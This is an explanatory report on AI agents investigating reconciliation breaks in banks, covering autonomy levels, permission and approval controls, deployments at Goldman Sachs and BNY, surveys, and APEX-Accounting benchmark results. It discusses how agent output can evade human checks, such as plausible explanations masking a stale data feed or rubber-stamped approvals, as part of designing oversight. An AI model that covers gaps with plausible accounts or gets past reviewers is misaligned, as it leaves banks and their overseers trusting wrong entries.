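# Limiting the autonomy of AI agents in bank reconciliation and other error-sensitive back-office work

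## Reconciliation work and the limits a bank can set on an agent

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same trades, balances or payments to find and explain differences. Banks do it daily because several departments and outside firms each keep their own record of every trade, and differences develop between them. A break is a difference that reconciliation has found but nobody has resolved yet. Most breaks are harmless, but a few are the first visible sign that a payment is about to leave in the wrong amount or for the wrong account, and telling them apart usually takes some investigation.

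Banks including Goldman Sachs and BNY have begun to hand part of that investigation to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps by calling software tools. It can query a ledger, read a confirmation, and choose its next query based on what it has found. Its autonomy is how much it may do before a person must decide or confirm. Banks have reason to limit that autonomy, since an agent saves minutes of an analyst's time on each break, while one unnoticed error can cost far more than all the saved time is worth.

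### From the trade to the ledger

A trade starts in the front office, where a trader agrees a price and quantity with a counterparty. Intuition's *Stage III and IV of the trade lifecycle* describes how the front office then books the trade (trade capture) and sends a ticket with the details to operations. Operations validates the details, confirms them with the counterparty and prepares the settlement instructions. *The Trade Life Cycle*, from the training firm Techcanvass, places a middle office between the front office and operations to add information the trader did not enter. A client that is an investment manager also sends an allocation, which states how much of the order goes to each of its underlying accounts. The trade then settles, and the buyer receives the securities and the seller receives the money.

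A subledger holds the details of each trade, and the general ledger holds the totals by account. The bank prepares its financial statements from the general ledger, which for most purposes is a system of record, meaning a database whose entries the bank treats as authoritative.

Banks compare these records at several points. Before settlement, a bank checks its booking against the counterparty's confirmation. After settlement, it checks its own positions and cash against the statements of the custodian or bank that holds them, and the subledger against the general ledger. A list of best practices for foreign-exchange operations from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York includes daily reconciliations of the general ledger and of positions and profit and loss. If the booking and the confirmation disagree, the bank still has time to correct one of them before any money moves, but by the time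 two ledgers disagree, the money has often gone.

### A $1,000 break

Suppose the bank buys 10,000 shares and the trader books them at $50.00, for a total of $500,000. The counterparty's confirmation gives a price of $50.10, for a total of $501,000. The security, the quantity and the date all agree, but the cash differs by 10,000 × $0.10, which creates a break of $1,000.

The figure does not show whether the trader mistyped the price, the counterparty did, or both sides now agree on $50.10 and one system still holds an old version. *AI agents in banking operations* (Panayotov, 2026) describes the last case from the point of view of an engineer who has built trade-processing systems for banks. A salesperson books a derivatives trade, notices a mistyped detail and amends it. The amendment takes time to pass through the chain of systems, and the original booking is already ahead of it. The reconciliation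 platform then finds that the quantities agree but the settlement amounts do not.

An analyst can mishandle the $1,000 difference in several ways. Changing the bank's price to $50.10, when the parties really agreed on $50.00, makes the bank overpay by $1,000. Worse, the two records now match, so comparing them again will not reveal the error. Closing the break without changing either record leaves two conflicting instructions in place, and the trade may fail to settle. Writing the difference off as too small to matter is risky because a faulty price feed may have caused it, in which case every other trade priced from that feed has the same fault.

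Finding the cause therefore comes before choosing the remedy. skills.sh's *break-trace* (2026), an instruction file for agents, explains how to trace the cause of a break between the two ledgers. The agent first fetches the general-ledger entry, with its posting date, source system, batch and preparer, and then the matching subledger transaction, with its trade and settlement dates, counterparty, source feed and exchange rate. It compares their attributes, and the one that differs is usually the cause. The agent then has to state in a single sentence which side did what, and why. The first four rows below follow the file's own examples, and the fifth is Panayotov's case.

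| Cause | What the records show | What resolves it | What a wrong closure does later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | The subledger posts on the trade date, the general ledger on the settlement date | Waiting for the later posting | A "correcting" entry counts the amount twice once the late posting arrives |
| Duplicate posting | The subledger holds one trade under two trade numbers | Suppressing the duplicate | Raising the general ledger to match gives the bank shares on paper that it does not own |
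| Exchange rate | One side converts at a 4 p.m. benchmark rate, the other at a data vendor's closing rate | Using the rate that policy names on both sides | Routine write-offs hide any real error of similar size |
| Account mapping | The subledger feeds account 11410, the mapping table points to 11420 | Correcting the mapping at its source | A one-off transfer clears today's balance, and the next trade reopens the break |
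| Amended trade | One record holds the old terms, the other the new | Letting the amendment reach both records | The bank settles on terms that the parties have replaced |

The size of a discrepancy is a poor guide to how serious it is. In the file's exchange-rate example, the two sides differ by 12 basis points, or 0.12 percent. That is $12,000 on a $10 million position, but the cause may only be that the two sides used reputable rates taken at different hours. The $1,000 break in the shares is smaller, but it may reflect a price the bank never agreed to.

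### One day to settle

The time available to find the cause depends on the settlement cycle, the standard interval between a trade and its settlement, written as T plus a number of business days. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, shortened the standard from T+5 to T+3 in 1993 and to T+2 in 2017. Its final rule (SEC, 2023) moved most broker-dealer transactions to T+1, with a compliance date of 28 May 2024, according to the SEC's investor bulletin *New “T+1” Settlement Cycle*. Because of the changeover, trades made on Friday 24 May and on Tuesday 28 May were both due to settle on Wednesday 29 May, according to SIFMA's *Primary Market Transactions under the T+1 Shortened Settlement Cycle*.

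The US rule also covers work before settlement. Broker-dealers must have agreements or procedures designed to complete allocations, confirmations and affirmations (the client's acceptance of the confirmed terms) by the end of the trade date.

Europe follows on 11 October 2027, when *Regulation (EU) 2025/2075 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) begins to require most trades on trading venues to settle no later than the next business day, with exemptions for certain securities loans and repurchase deals. The United Kingdom has chosen the same date and Switzerland the same month, according to *About T+1 settlement* from the FCA, the British conduct regulator.

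One European deadline takes effect sooner, on 7 December 2026. From that date, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending the regulatory technical standards* (2026) requires professional clients to get their allocations and confirmations to the investment firm by 23:00 Central European Time on the trade date. The old rules let some of them wait until noon on the following business day, so the change removes up to thirteen hours. The Commission also repeats an industry argument that T+1 may leave two core business hours between the end of trading and the start of settlement. That figure comes from a 2022 paper by a trade association of banks and counts only core hours, but nobody disputes that T+1 leaves less time. *EU move to next-day securities settlement puts pressure on post-trade operations* (Salvador, 2026) explains that when an account, a quantity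 or a settlement location does not match, staff have fewer hours to correct the mistake if it is left until the next morning.

EU law imposes cash penalties on participants whose trades fail to settle on time. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, adds in *Preparing for the EU T+1 settlement cycle* (2026) that other firms may become less willing to trade with one that is persistently late. A bank can therefore lose out on a break either by closing it wrongly or by investigating it properly but too late.

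### What fixed matching leaves to people

Software has matched trades for decades. The industry's aim is straight-through processing, which the SEC defines as automating the whole path from execution to settlement without manual intervention. It works well for standard trades in standard formats. Ordinary code compares the fields, pairs the records that agree and sends the rest to a queue.

The labour in reconciliation goes into the queue of exceptions. Panayotov recalls a system he helped to build fifteen years ago for a bank's structured products. It handled every event its programmers had foreseen and sent everything else to a person as a work item. It read only the fields it was programmed to read, and the way people resolved exceptions did not change how it handled later ones. Robotic process automation, a later technique in which software repeats a fixed sequence of steps, had the same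 problem because it simply failed on unexpected cases.

McKinsey's *Can agentic AI solve the “last-mile” automation challenge for CIB?* gives a similar account of capital markets, where small expert teams handle products that vary by client and jurisdiction. Cases differ so much that the upkeep of automation rules cancels out the gain. McKinsey also reports that a top-ten investment bank raised productivity in its instrument-data operations by roughly 40 percent by automating repetitive steps, so fixed automation is useful where the work repeats. A promotional article on PostTrade 360, an industry site, attributes the difficulty to unwritten knowledge, such as the quirks of particular accounts, which analysts adjust for without thinking. Even basic matching is not fully automated. In *DTCC warns of European settlement risks ahead of T+1 transition*, Jakubowski (2026) reports research by the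 clearing company DTCC and the firm ValueExchange, which found that 68 percent of firms still rely on some manual trade matching.

A language-model agent can take on part of the investigation because nobody has to specify its steps in advance. For the $1,000 break, it can look for an amendment still in transit, read the counterparty's message to see which version it confirmed, and check whether the account has an open dispute. If it finds the amendment, it can stop there; otherwise, it can look at other trades from the same price feed. It can also read free text, which field-by-field matching cannot use. But it lacks the old code's main strength, which was giving the same verdict every time on the same inputs. McKinsey and PostTrade 360 are both enthusiastic about agents in this role, but neither gives an error rate for them.

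### Four degrees of autonomy

A bank that wants this help must still decide what the agent may do with its findings. It has roughly four options, and its choice affects what happens to the $1,000 break.

1. *It reports.* The agent writes that the bank booked $50.00, the counterparty confirmed $50.10, and an amendment to $50.10 is waiting in the booking system. A person decides what to do and does it.
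2. *It proposes and a person confirms.* The agent prepares the correction or the closure with its evidence. No record changes until someone accepts it.
3. *It acts within limits and reports afterwards.* The agent closes breaks of the permitted kinds and sizes itself. People read the list later, or a sample of it.
4. *It acts alone.* The agent decides every case and carries out its decision, and no person reviews the results as a matter of routine.

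The largest step in autonomy is from proposing entries to posting them. As long as a person must confirm each entry, a wrong one reaches the system of record only if the agent errs and the person misses the error. Once the agent may act within limits without confirmation, its error alone can put a wrong entry in the system, and review can only correct it afterwards.

Sales language blurs this distinction. PostTrade 360 describes five stages of maturity. In the last, "autonomous" AI handles most of the reconciliation, but people still review and approve the actions it proposes, which is the second degree on the list above. "Autonomous" here refers to how much of the investigation the agent does, and readers can infer little from it about the agent's power to change a record.

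A bank can also vary the degree of autonomy by case. In Panayotov's recommended design, an agent may propose to close a break when the difference is within tolerance, the largest difference that policy allows to be closed without investigation. Above the tolerance, the agent only reports. It must escalate the case, which means handing it to a person to decide, with its findings so far but no recommendation.

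### Four kinds of limit

An agent's degree of autonomy is a policy, and the bank needs a way to enforce it. Enforcement methods fall into four groups, each of which has gaps.

Limits on tools and data determine which systems the agent can reach and whether it can write to them. An agent with read-only access to both ledgers cannot post a wrong entry, however badly it reasons. The *break-trace* file contains instructions only to fetch records, compare them and state a cause, but an instruction is weaker than a missing permission because a model can fail to follow it. With read-only access, a person must enter every correction, and may still enter a wrong one if the agent's explanation is wrong but sounds right.

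Limits on amounts and case types determine which breaks the agent may handle. A $500 tolerance would send the $1,000 break to a person, while a $2,000 tolerance would let the agent propose closing it. It also matters whether the agent or separate code applies the tolerance. Panayotov compares two arrangements. In the first, the agent reads the policy, judges the difference acceptable and reports a confidence of 0.91, so the only test of its conclusion is its own reading of the policy. In the second, the agent must call a fixed check, written in ordinary code with no model in it, that always returns the same result for the same inputs. The agent cannot submit a proposal that contradicts that result.

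Even a perfect check of the amount can miss large errors. A hundred wrong closures of $900 each pass a $1,000 tolerance but add up to $90,000. Errors can also cancel, so that two mistakes of $400,000 and $399,500 in opposite directions appear in a total as a difference of $500. This is one reason to restrict the types of case an agent may close as well as the amounts.

The bank can require the agent to hand over every unfinished case at a set hour before the cut-off, the time by which a record must be matched, corrected or sent for settlement to happen on schedule. Setting the hour too early wastes some of the agent's working time, but setting it too late leaves reviewers with a pile of cases and no time to read them. The age of the data also needs a limit. Panayotov warns that a feed can go stale while the agent keeps writing plausible explanations that cover the gap and every dashboard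 indicator stays green.

The last kind of limit is human approval. At a human checkpoint, work stops until a named person approves it, rejects it or takes over. Banks had this control long before they had computers. Under this rule, called maker-checker, the person who prepares a transaction never approves it. It guards against fraud, because a thief would need an accomplice, and against honest error, because a second person looks at the figures afresh. For the break in the shares, whoever prepares the change from $50.00 to $50.10 cannot also release it.

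When an agent is the maker and an analyst is the checker, the rule is still formally met, but its second benefit is less certain because the analyst may see only what the agent has assembled. A document that the agent overlooked would then be missing from the review too. Panayotov's answer is to link every statement in a proposal to its source, so that the analyst can open the booking or the confirmation directly. McKinsey instead describes a "critic" agent that checks the other agents' work before it moves on. A critic may well catch slips, but if it runs on the same model and reads the same documents, it can misread them in the same way, and it is hard to see it as the separate person the rule requires.

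Approval is also the limit that banks will be most tempted to relax, since it uses the most labour. Panayotov would let them relax it gradually. Under his proposal, the bank records how often analysts accept the agent's proposals for each type of case. Where the rate has stayed high, it drops the confirmation step, starting with the narrowest and best-evidenced types. He concedes that the rate can overstate the agent's accuracy, because an analyst under pressure will confirm proposals without checking them. A second analyst therefore reworks a sample of the confirmed cases from the evidence, without seeing the first decision. These checks continue after the agent has begun to close cases by itself. He leaves each bank to decide what rate is high enough.

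## Goldman Sachs and BNY: agents in bank operations

No large bank appears to have published the record of accepted proposals that Panayotov would want to see before a bank removes the confirmation step. Goldman Sachs and BNY have discussed their agents in interviews, on earnings calls and through suppliers, but they have disclosed much more about design and speed than about mistakes, on which they have said very little.

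### Goldman's agents for trade accounting

In February 2026 Goldman Sachs disclosed that it was building agents with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for two back-office jobs, trade accounting and client onboarding. Much of the work in trade accounting is reconciliation. In client onboarding, the bank establishes who a new client is and who owns it, a duty known as know-your-customer (KYC). The fullest public account is probably American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding*, which draws on an interview with Marco Argenti, Goldman's chief information officer.

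Goldman's developers had started using a version of Claude two years earlier with Devin, a programming agent from Cognition. A developer set the specification and the intended result, the agent wrote and tested the code, and people reviewed it. Argenti says this gave the bank confidence that Claude could carry out tasks by itself. But errors are easier to catch early in code than in a ledger. A developer can test new code before anyone depends on it, whereas a plausible but wrong explanation of a break may only come to light after the trade has settled.

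To design the new agents, engineers from Goldman and Anthropic watched how the staff who do the work used their computers, how the process ran in practice and where it slowed down. They then looked for steps that an agent could improve. This is a sensible way to learn the unwritten knowledge that fixed automation misses. Engineers may also pick up shortcuts this way that staff should not take, and Argenti does not explain how they told these apart from useful knowledge.

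He describes the result as "a lot of micro decisions within boundaries", which the model makes by reasoning because no rule covers them. The agent reads documents, extracts the names of people and companies, and decides whether to ask for another document. If a client and a spouse both own part of a company, it works out that the spouse needs a separate KYC check.

These examples all come from onboarding, and Argenti gives none from trade accounting, where the boundaries could matter more. An agent that looks for a late amendment behind the $1,000 break and finds nothing has wasted a few seconds. But if it decides that $1,000 is immaterial, the break closes and nobody looks for the cause. Both decisions are small, but a bank could reasonably let the agent search for amendments and forbid it to close the break. Anthropic publishes a template for an agent that reconciles ledgers, but there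 is no public evidence of whether Goldman's agents follow it.

### Why exceptions call for a model

American Banker suggested to Argenti that ordinary software should be able to do trade accounting and KYC without an expensive language model, because both follow rules. He replied that if ordinary software were enough, Goldman would not have thousands of people doing the work. Rules-based systems already handle most cases, and people handle the exceptions, such as a driver's license that is about to expire. Argenti argues that a model can reason through these exceptions one at a time and, together with the rules, bring the bank "really close to 100%".

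The argument fits what engineers and consultants report about exception queues, and it explains why a bank would add a model to its existing software instead of replacing it. But it establishes only that the rules don't cover every case. Whether the model decides the remaining cases correctly is harder to check, because they often have no ready-made answer to compare with. In context, the "100%" refers to the share of the work that the combined system can handle, and the system could still get some of that work wrong.

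The article's figures are inconsistent. It paraphrases Argenti as saying that a bank processing hundreds of millions of transactions a day would face thousands of exceptions if 1 percent did not fit the rules. But 1 percent of 100 million is 1 million. Thousands of exceptions would mean that only about one transaction in 100,000 fell outside the rules. The reporter may have introduced the error in paraphrasing.

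The number of exceptions determines what kind of oversight is practical for a bank. If a reviewer needs two minutes to approve an agent's proposal, 5,000 exceptions a day would take about 170 hours to review, or roughly 21 people working eight-hour shifts. One million a day would take more than 4,000 people. If the agent got 1 percent of its cases wrong, reviewers would have 50 errors a day to find at the lower volume and 10,000 at the higher. A bank with the higher volume would be under heavy pressure to let the agent act without confirmation.

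### Human review and checks in code

Goldman pairs its agents with rules systems and human oversight, according to American Banker. The article does not specify at which step a person approves the work, or whether an agent can write to the ledger. Argenti says the same group of people, working with agents, can handle "five to ten times the cases", or finish them sooner. This is an executive's estimate, and he gives no baseline, period or count of cases to support it.

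It also leaves little time for review. An analyst who spends 12 minutes on each case completes 40 in an eight-hour day. At five times that number, the analyst has 2.4 minutes for each case, and at ten times, 1.2 minutes. That may be plenty if the agent has laid out the booking, the confirmation and the amendment side by side, but it is too little if the analyst has to find those documents again to check that the agent missed nothing.

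Arguing that AI should help staff spot fraud, Argenti remarks that people's instincts are sharper in the morning than after lunch or towards the end of a shift. The same decline affects an analyst approving the two-hundredth proposal of the day shortly before the cut-off.

His colleague Chris Churchman runs Marquee, Goldman's digital platform for institutional clients. In a podcast interview summarised by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *高盛的“AI实战”*, he argued that output with 90 percent of its facts right may be worth nothing, because the user does not know which 10 percent are wrong and has to check everything. Goldman therefore wants its Marquee AI tool, which so far only its own staff use, to tie every important statement to a research document, a trading-desk comment or a calculation that someone can audit.

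Churchman also doubts that a model can tell the facts it was given from the details it filled in. Jonathan Pelosi, Anthropic's head of financial services, is more optimistic. He told American Banker that no AI system can guarantee zero errors, but that Claude is trained to flag uncertainty when data are ambiguous or incomplete, and that every output includes its sources. Neither man cites a measurement. The disagreement matters for reconciliation because a bank that escalates only the cases its agent flags as uncertain relies on the agent to recognize when it is uncertain.

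Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, puts more weight on the systems around the model. He stresses that Claude is not the system of record. It extracts and compares data in a layer above the accounting platform, so its mistakes stay out of the books if something catches them first.

Bandyopadhyay points out that ordinary programs can verify many trade-accounting outputs. If Claude extracts a settlement amount from a document, a program can compare that amount with the ledger entry. This should work well for records that ought to agree, but it is less conclusive for a break, where the records disagree by definition. An agent that correctly reads $501,000 from the counterparty's confirmation would fail the check if the bank's ledger shows $500,000. A better program would use only the confirmation, multiplying its 10,000 shares by its price of $50.10 and comparing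 the result with the amount the agent read. That would catch a misread digit, but it would not establish which price the two parties agreed on.

### What has gone live since February

As of early December 2026, no public report appears to confirm that Goldman's trade-accounting agents are handling live work. American Banker's headline describes Goldman as equipping agents, but the article's text reports that the bank "has laid out plans". In July, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) still described the project only as a partnership to automate accounting, client vetting and onboarding.

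Goldman's management had been cautious about figures even before the announcement. On the bank's earnings call of 15 January 2026, the Wells Fargo analyst Mike Mayo complained that his questions about AI always got answers "at a 10,000-foot level". David Solomon, the chief executive, replied that Goldman had chosen six processes to change and had begun in the autumn. He said he had hoped to disclose more, but the bank did not have "the full confidence to put information out publicly". He promised more detail over the following quarters, according to The Stack's *Goldman Sachs CEO teases 6 specific processes its attacking with AI* (2026).

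That detail may not cover reconciliation, because trade accounting is not among the six areas. Banking Exchange's *Goldman Sachs puts AI at core of new strategy* lists them as lending, support for sales staff, dealings with suppliers, company-wide risk, reports to regulators, and client onboarding with its KYC checks.

PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reports that Goldman now restricts Claude Code and Microsoft's GitHub coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists. Cornelißen (2026), in *Goldman Sachs*, relays a Bloomberg report that traders had used the tools to monitor clients' trading flows, and considers the bank's justification weak. As recently as July, Argenti had praised staff outside the technology division for building their own solutions. The restriction does not apply to the trade-accounting agents and is no evidence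 about their progress. It limits who may direct an agent, which is a different control from limiting what the agent can do.

### BNY's digital employees

BNY, the custodian bank also known as Bank of New York Mellon, has gone further than Goldman Sachs and disclosed more. It calls its agents "digital employees". Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) explains that a digital employee can be a bundle of several agents with its own login and email address. BNY had more than 100 in October 2025 and nearly 140 by the time of Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, the most detailed description of their work. Microsoft supplies BNY with cloud computing and AI assistants, so it has a commercial interest in describing that work favorably.

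The payments team's problem resembled an exception queue in reconciliation. Every day, thousands of payments needed manual repair because a country code was missing or an address was malformed. BNY first tried robotic process automation, but Rachel Lewis, who leads AI enablement in the bank's operations, recalls that maintaining the scripts took so much effort that staff were in effect doing two jobs.

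Her team then helped build a digital employee with one narrow task. It reads the vendor's address on a cross-border payment and queries a mapping service to determine, for example, whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia. It validates the country code and submits the corrected payment for a person to review. According to Microsoft, the narrow scope is deliberate and makes the agent easier to trust and audit.

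Press reports describe the same agents as autonomous, although a person still approves their work in the cases described here. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Digital Workers Have Arrived in Banking*, digital employees can work autonomously because they have their own logins and use the same applications as human staff. In the newspaper's example, a digital engineer finds a vulnerability in the bank's software, writes a patch and passes it to a human manager for approval, just as a person confirms the agent's proposal in the payment case.

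BNY began with two types of digital employee, one for code vulnerabilities and one for payment instructions, and ran up to a few dozen copies of each. Each copy works within one team so that none has broad access to the company's information, according to Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails*, which cites Leigh-Ann Russell, BNY's chief information officer.

A separate login also lets a bank record which changes came from an agent, withdraw one copy's permissions without affecting anyone else, and block the login that prepared a payment from releasing it. Confining each copy to a team limits how much data a faulty copy can see or damage, but it does less against an error that all the copies share. If they all run on the same model and instructions, a type of address that misleads one will probably mislead the others.

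Every digital employee has a human supervisor, who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. Almazora quotes Robin Vince, the chief executive, describing the manager of an assistant nicknamed Payment Pete as responsible for its training and quality control. Supervisors watch a dashboard that shows volumes, cycle times, missed transactions and approval outcomes. Before any agent goes into service, it must pass a sixteen-step process of review boards, compliance gates and model-risk evaluations. Microsoft does not report how much staff time all this takes, which makes the net saving hard to judge.

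Lewis sees payment validations that used to take five or six minutes clear in under 30 seconds, a cut of at least 90 percent. Open investigations in payments reportedly fell by nearly 80 percent. These are operational figures, whereas Goldman has offered only an estimate, but they measure speed and workload rather than accuracy. Microsoft does not make clear whether the 30 seconds include the human review. The count of open investigations doesn't show errors, because it falls whether an investigation is closed correctly or wrongly.

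The dashboard's record of approvals comes closer to measuring accuracy, but Microsoft's one story about it shows how hard such a record is to interpret. Reviewers were sending back some of the payment agent's responses. The team concluded that the responses were not wrong and that the reviewers were following old work habits. That may well be right, but the same pattern would appear if experienced staff had noticed something the team missed. Panayotov's blind second review of a sample would help distinguish between these explanations. Microsoft does not say whether BNY does this.

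A second digital employee gathers records from several systems when a client asks why a transfer has not settled, then drafts a reply for a human manager to review. Clients now get same-day answers to inquiries that once took days. Microsoft says that BNY's digital employees also do reconciliation, but does not describe how. The evidence from BNY is therefore mostly about repairing payments, where a map can often provide the answer, and there is seldom a similar outside reference for resolving a trade break.

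### Scotiabank's reconciliation reports

Scotiabank's example is closer to reconciliation but much less detailed. Technology Record (2025) reports that the Canadian bank has largely automated reconciliation reports that once took up to 20 hours. Matt Loos, its managing director of global payments, told a Microsoft-led session at the Sibos banking conference that agents clean the data, structure them so that different systems can exchange them, and match them to create reports for clients.

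"Up to 20 hours" is the worst case before the change, and "largely automated" does not specify how much time people still spend. The agents produce a report, and Loos does not describe them as changing any ledger entry or payment. A wrong match could still mislead a client or colleague who relies on the report. This is a cautious place to begin, but it gives little evidence of how the same agents would perform if they could post corrections.

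### How much autonomy firms report

The best recent figures on autonomy come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey the Bank of England conducted with the FCA. The 196 firms that responded included insurers and investment firms as well as banks, and 105 of them completed the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80 percent of those 105 firms had deployed agents.

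The firms could report several levels of autonomy at once. Eighty percent used agents to support decisions, 46 percent had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22 percent had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2 percent, or about two firms, had agents that start and complete actions with limited human involvement. No more than 9 percent used agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, or planned to within the next year.

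The 46 percent matters more for back-office work than the 2 percent that made the headlines. An agent that acts within predefined rules may be closing small breaks without anyone confirming each one. It may equally be sorting emails, and many of these firms probably had nothing riskier in mind, since the most common agents were for coding and office productivity.

Few firms reported broad autonomy, but their oversight still had gaps. Of the firms, 94 percent had company-wide AI policies or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based partly on Financial Times reporting, adds that only 24 percent claimed a deep understanding of the AI systems they buy from suppliers. Most relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. All of these findings are based on the firms' own answers.

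Other surveys give very different results, partly because they count different things. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* covers the Bank of England's 2024 survey, and CIO Dive reports on one by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit. Almazora cites a poll by the consultancy KPMG. EMARKETER's *Banks need a plan for agentic AI* describes an American Banker survey commissioned by the vendor SoundHound AI.

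| Survey | What it counts | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA, 2026 | UK financial firms | 2% have broadly autonomous agents | DIGIT |
| Bank of England, 2024 | AI use cases in UK finance | 2% involve fully autonomous decisions | The Stack |
| Cloud Security Alliance, June 2026 | Financial firms | 62% have deployed agents, and 93% of those give them autonomy | CIO Dive |
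| KPMG, June 2026 | Banks | 51% are piloting agents | Almazora |
| American Banker for SoundHound AI | Banking leaders | 18% say their bank is actively deploying agents, 33% that it is piloting them | EMARKETER |

The Cloud Security Alliance's figures imply that about 58 percent of all financial firms give agents autonomy, against 2 percent in the British survey. Differences between the samples can hardly explain a gap that wide. If "autonomy" includes acting within predefined rules, the British figure rises to 46 percent and most of the gap disappears. One of the two 2 percent figures in the table is a share of use cases and the other is a share of firms, so they do not show that autonomy has stayed the same since 2024.

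Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, says in American Banker's *Digital workers are coming. Managing them is a new challenge* that in 2025 he had yet to see a bank agent run without direct human supervision. One of his clients was considering using agents as the checker in "four eyes checks", a form of the maker-checker rule for high-value payments and settlement instructions. Adding an agent to the two people already involved could only improve the check, as long as they stayed as careful as before, but replacing one of them would remove an independent human judgement just before the money leaves.

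### Doubts about the claims, and the missing error rates

Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise skepticism about banks' claims of AI adoption because there is no clear definition and no way to measure the return. The deployments above support both points. BNY counts bundles of agents as employees, Goldman talks about agents it may not yet have deployed, and Scotiabank uses "agent" for software that prepares reports. KPMG's head of US banking, quoted by Almazora, says investors have begun to ask where the returns are.

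Bank executives told the research firm Evident that as agents' tasks grow more complex, the agents become harder to monitor and their mistakes harder to trace. Another executive in Evident's *Why agentic is so hard* said the main difficulty was connecting agents to the bank's old mainframes. Chabria studied 5,000 banking processes and found that most needed a complete redesign before an agent could take over part of them. Wong (2026) likewise argues in *Can AI beat exceptions out of the back office?* that agents can help with exceptions only after operations teams have sorted out their own processes. Claims about how many cases each analyst can handle usually leave out the cost of that preparation.

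In 2025 the research firm Gartner predicted that companies would shut down 40 percent of agent projects by 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak risk controls. The forecast covers all industries, and BNY's growing numbers are evidence against it for at least one bank.

The more serious gap is the lack of published data on errors. Goldman has not published how often its agents name the wrong cause of a break, or how often reviewers accept a wrong answer. The public accounts of BNY do not give the share of corrected payments that are wrong when they reach the reviewer, or the share still wrong when they leave the bank. Scotiabank has not published its rates of false and missed matches. None of the three has published an error rate for the staff who previously did the work, so even if error rates for the agents were released, there would be no staff rates to compare them with. Public benchmarks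 such as APEX-Accounting test how accurately agents do accounting tasks, but they cannot provide the error rate for a particular bank's records and reviewers.

A rough calculation for BNY's payment repairs shows how much those numbers matter. Suppose the agent handles 3,000 payments a day and saves four and a half minutes on each, after review time. That saves 225 hours a day, worth $11,250 at $50 an hour. If 1 percent of its corrections are wrong and reviewers miss one error in ten, three wrong payments leave the bank each day. Assuming that staff made no such errors before, these payments cancel out the saving if they cost an average of $3,750 each. With an agent error rate of 0.1 percent, that threshold rises to $37,500. BNY can presumably do this calculation with real figures, since its dashboard already records approval outcomes.

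## APEX-Accounting: how consistently agents get accounting right

Since banks have not published how often their agents make mistakes, the best public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. The most useful one for reconciliation is probably APEX-Accounting. Mercor, which sells expert-written data to AI developers, released it in July 2026 with Ramp, which makes accounting software. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) ran each of nine models eight times on every task. The repeats matter because an agent may explain a break correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

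### Ten invented companies

Forty-two accountants, with a median of 11 years' experience, built ten fictional companies for the test. Each company has its own ledger, spreadsheets and PDFs, frozen at the end of a month, and the accountants planted contradictions among the files. They then wrote 160 tasks, 16 for each company. Sixty-one are reconciliations, in which the agent must compare two sources and explain or correct the differences. The others involve entering transactions, building schedules and accruals, and explaining why results differ from budget.

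The agent receives a short request, with no list of files and no method. It has to find the seven or eight files it needs, work through them with up to 91 tools, and write its answer as a message. Another model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, grades that message against a rubric of yes-or-no criteria written by the accountants. A reconciliation task has about 15 criteria on average. When three experts graded 1,687 criteria, the grading model's verdicts matched their majority verdict on 97.1 percent.

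The main score is the average share of criteria a model meets across three of its eight runs. Benchek and colleagues also report how often a model passes a task, meaning that it meets every criterion. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a model passes on a single run. Pass@8 is the share it passes at least once in eight runs, and Pass^8 is the share it passes all eight times. A bank that wants to rely on an agent unattended should care most about Pass^8.

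| Model | Criteria met, reconciliation | Criteria met, all tasks | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.4% | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.2% | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.1% | 42.7% | 4.0% | 14.5% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 47.4% | 40.8% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 0.0% |
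| Kimi K2.7 Code | 40.5% | 37.0% | 2.9% | 11.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.6% | 32.4% | 2.6% | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 28.5% | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |

Every model did slightly better on reconciliation than on the tasks overall, but even the best missed about 40 percent of the reconciliation criteria. Hardly any model was consistent. GPT-5.6 Sol's 2.6 percent is about four tasks, about one more than each of the next two models.

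The pass rates also show that Claude Fable 5's successes are concentrated in a few tasks that it passes often, while it fails most of the rest repeatedly. If it had the same 9.5 percent chance of passing each task on each run, it would have passed about 55 percent of the tasks at least once in eight runs, and almost none of them all eight times. Instead, it passed 20.1 percent at least once and 1.9 percent every time. On 93 of the 160 tasks, no model passed on any run.

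### How hard the test is

These figures understate how well the agents would do on ordinary work. Benchek and colleagues started with 599 tasks, but leading models scored too well on them to be told apart, so the researchers kept only the companies on which three of those models did worst.

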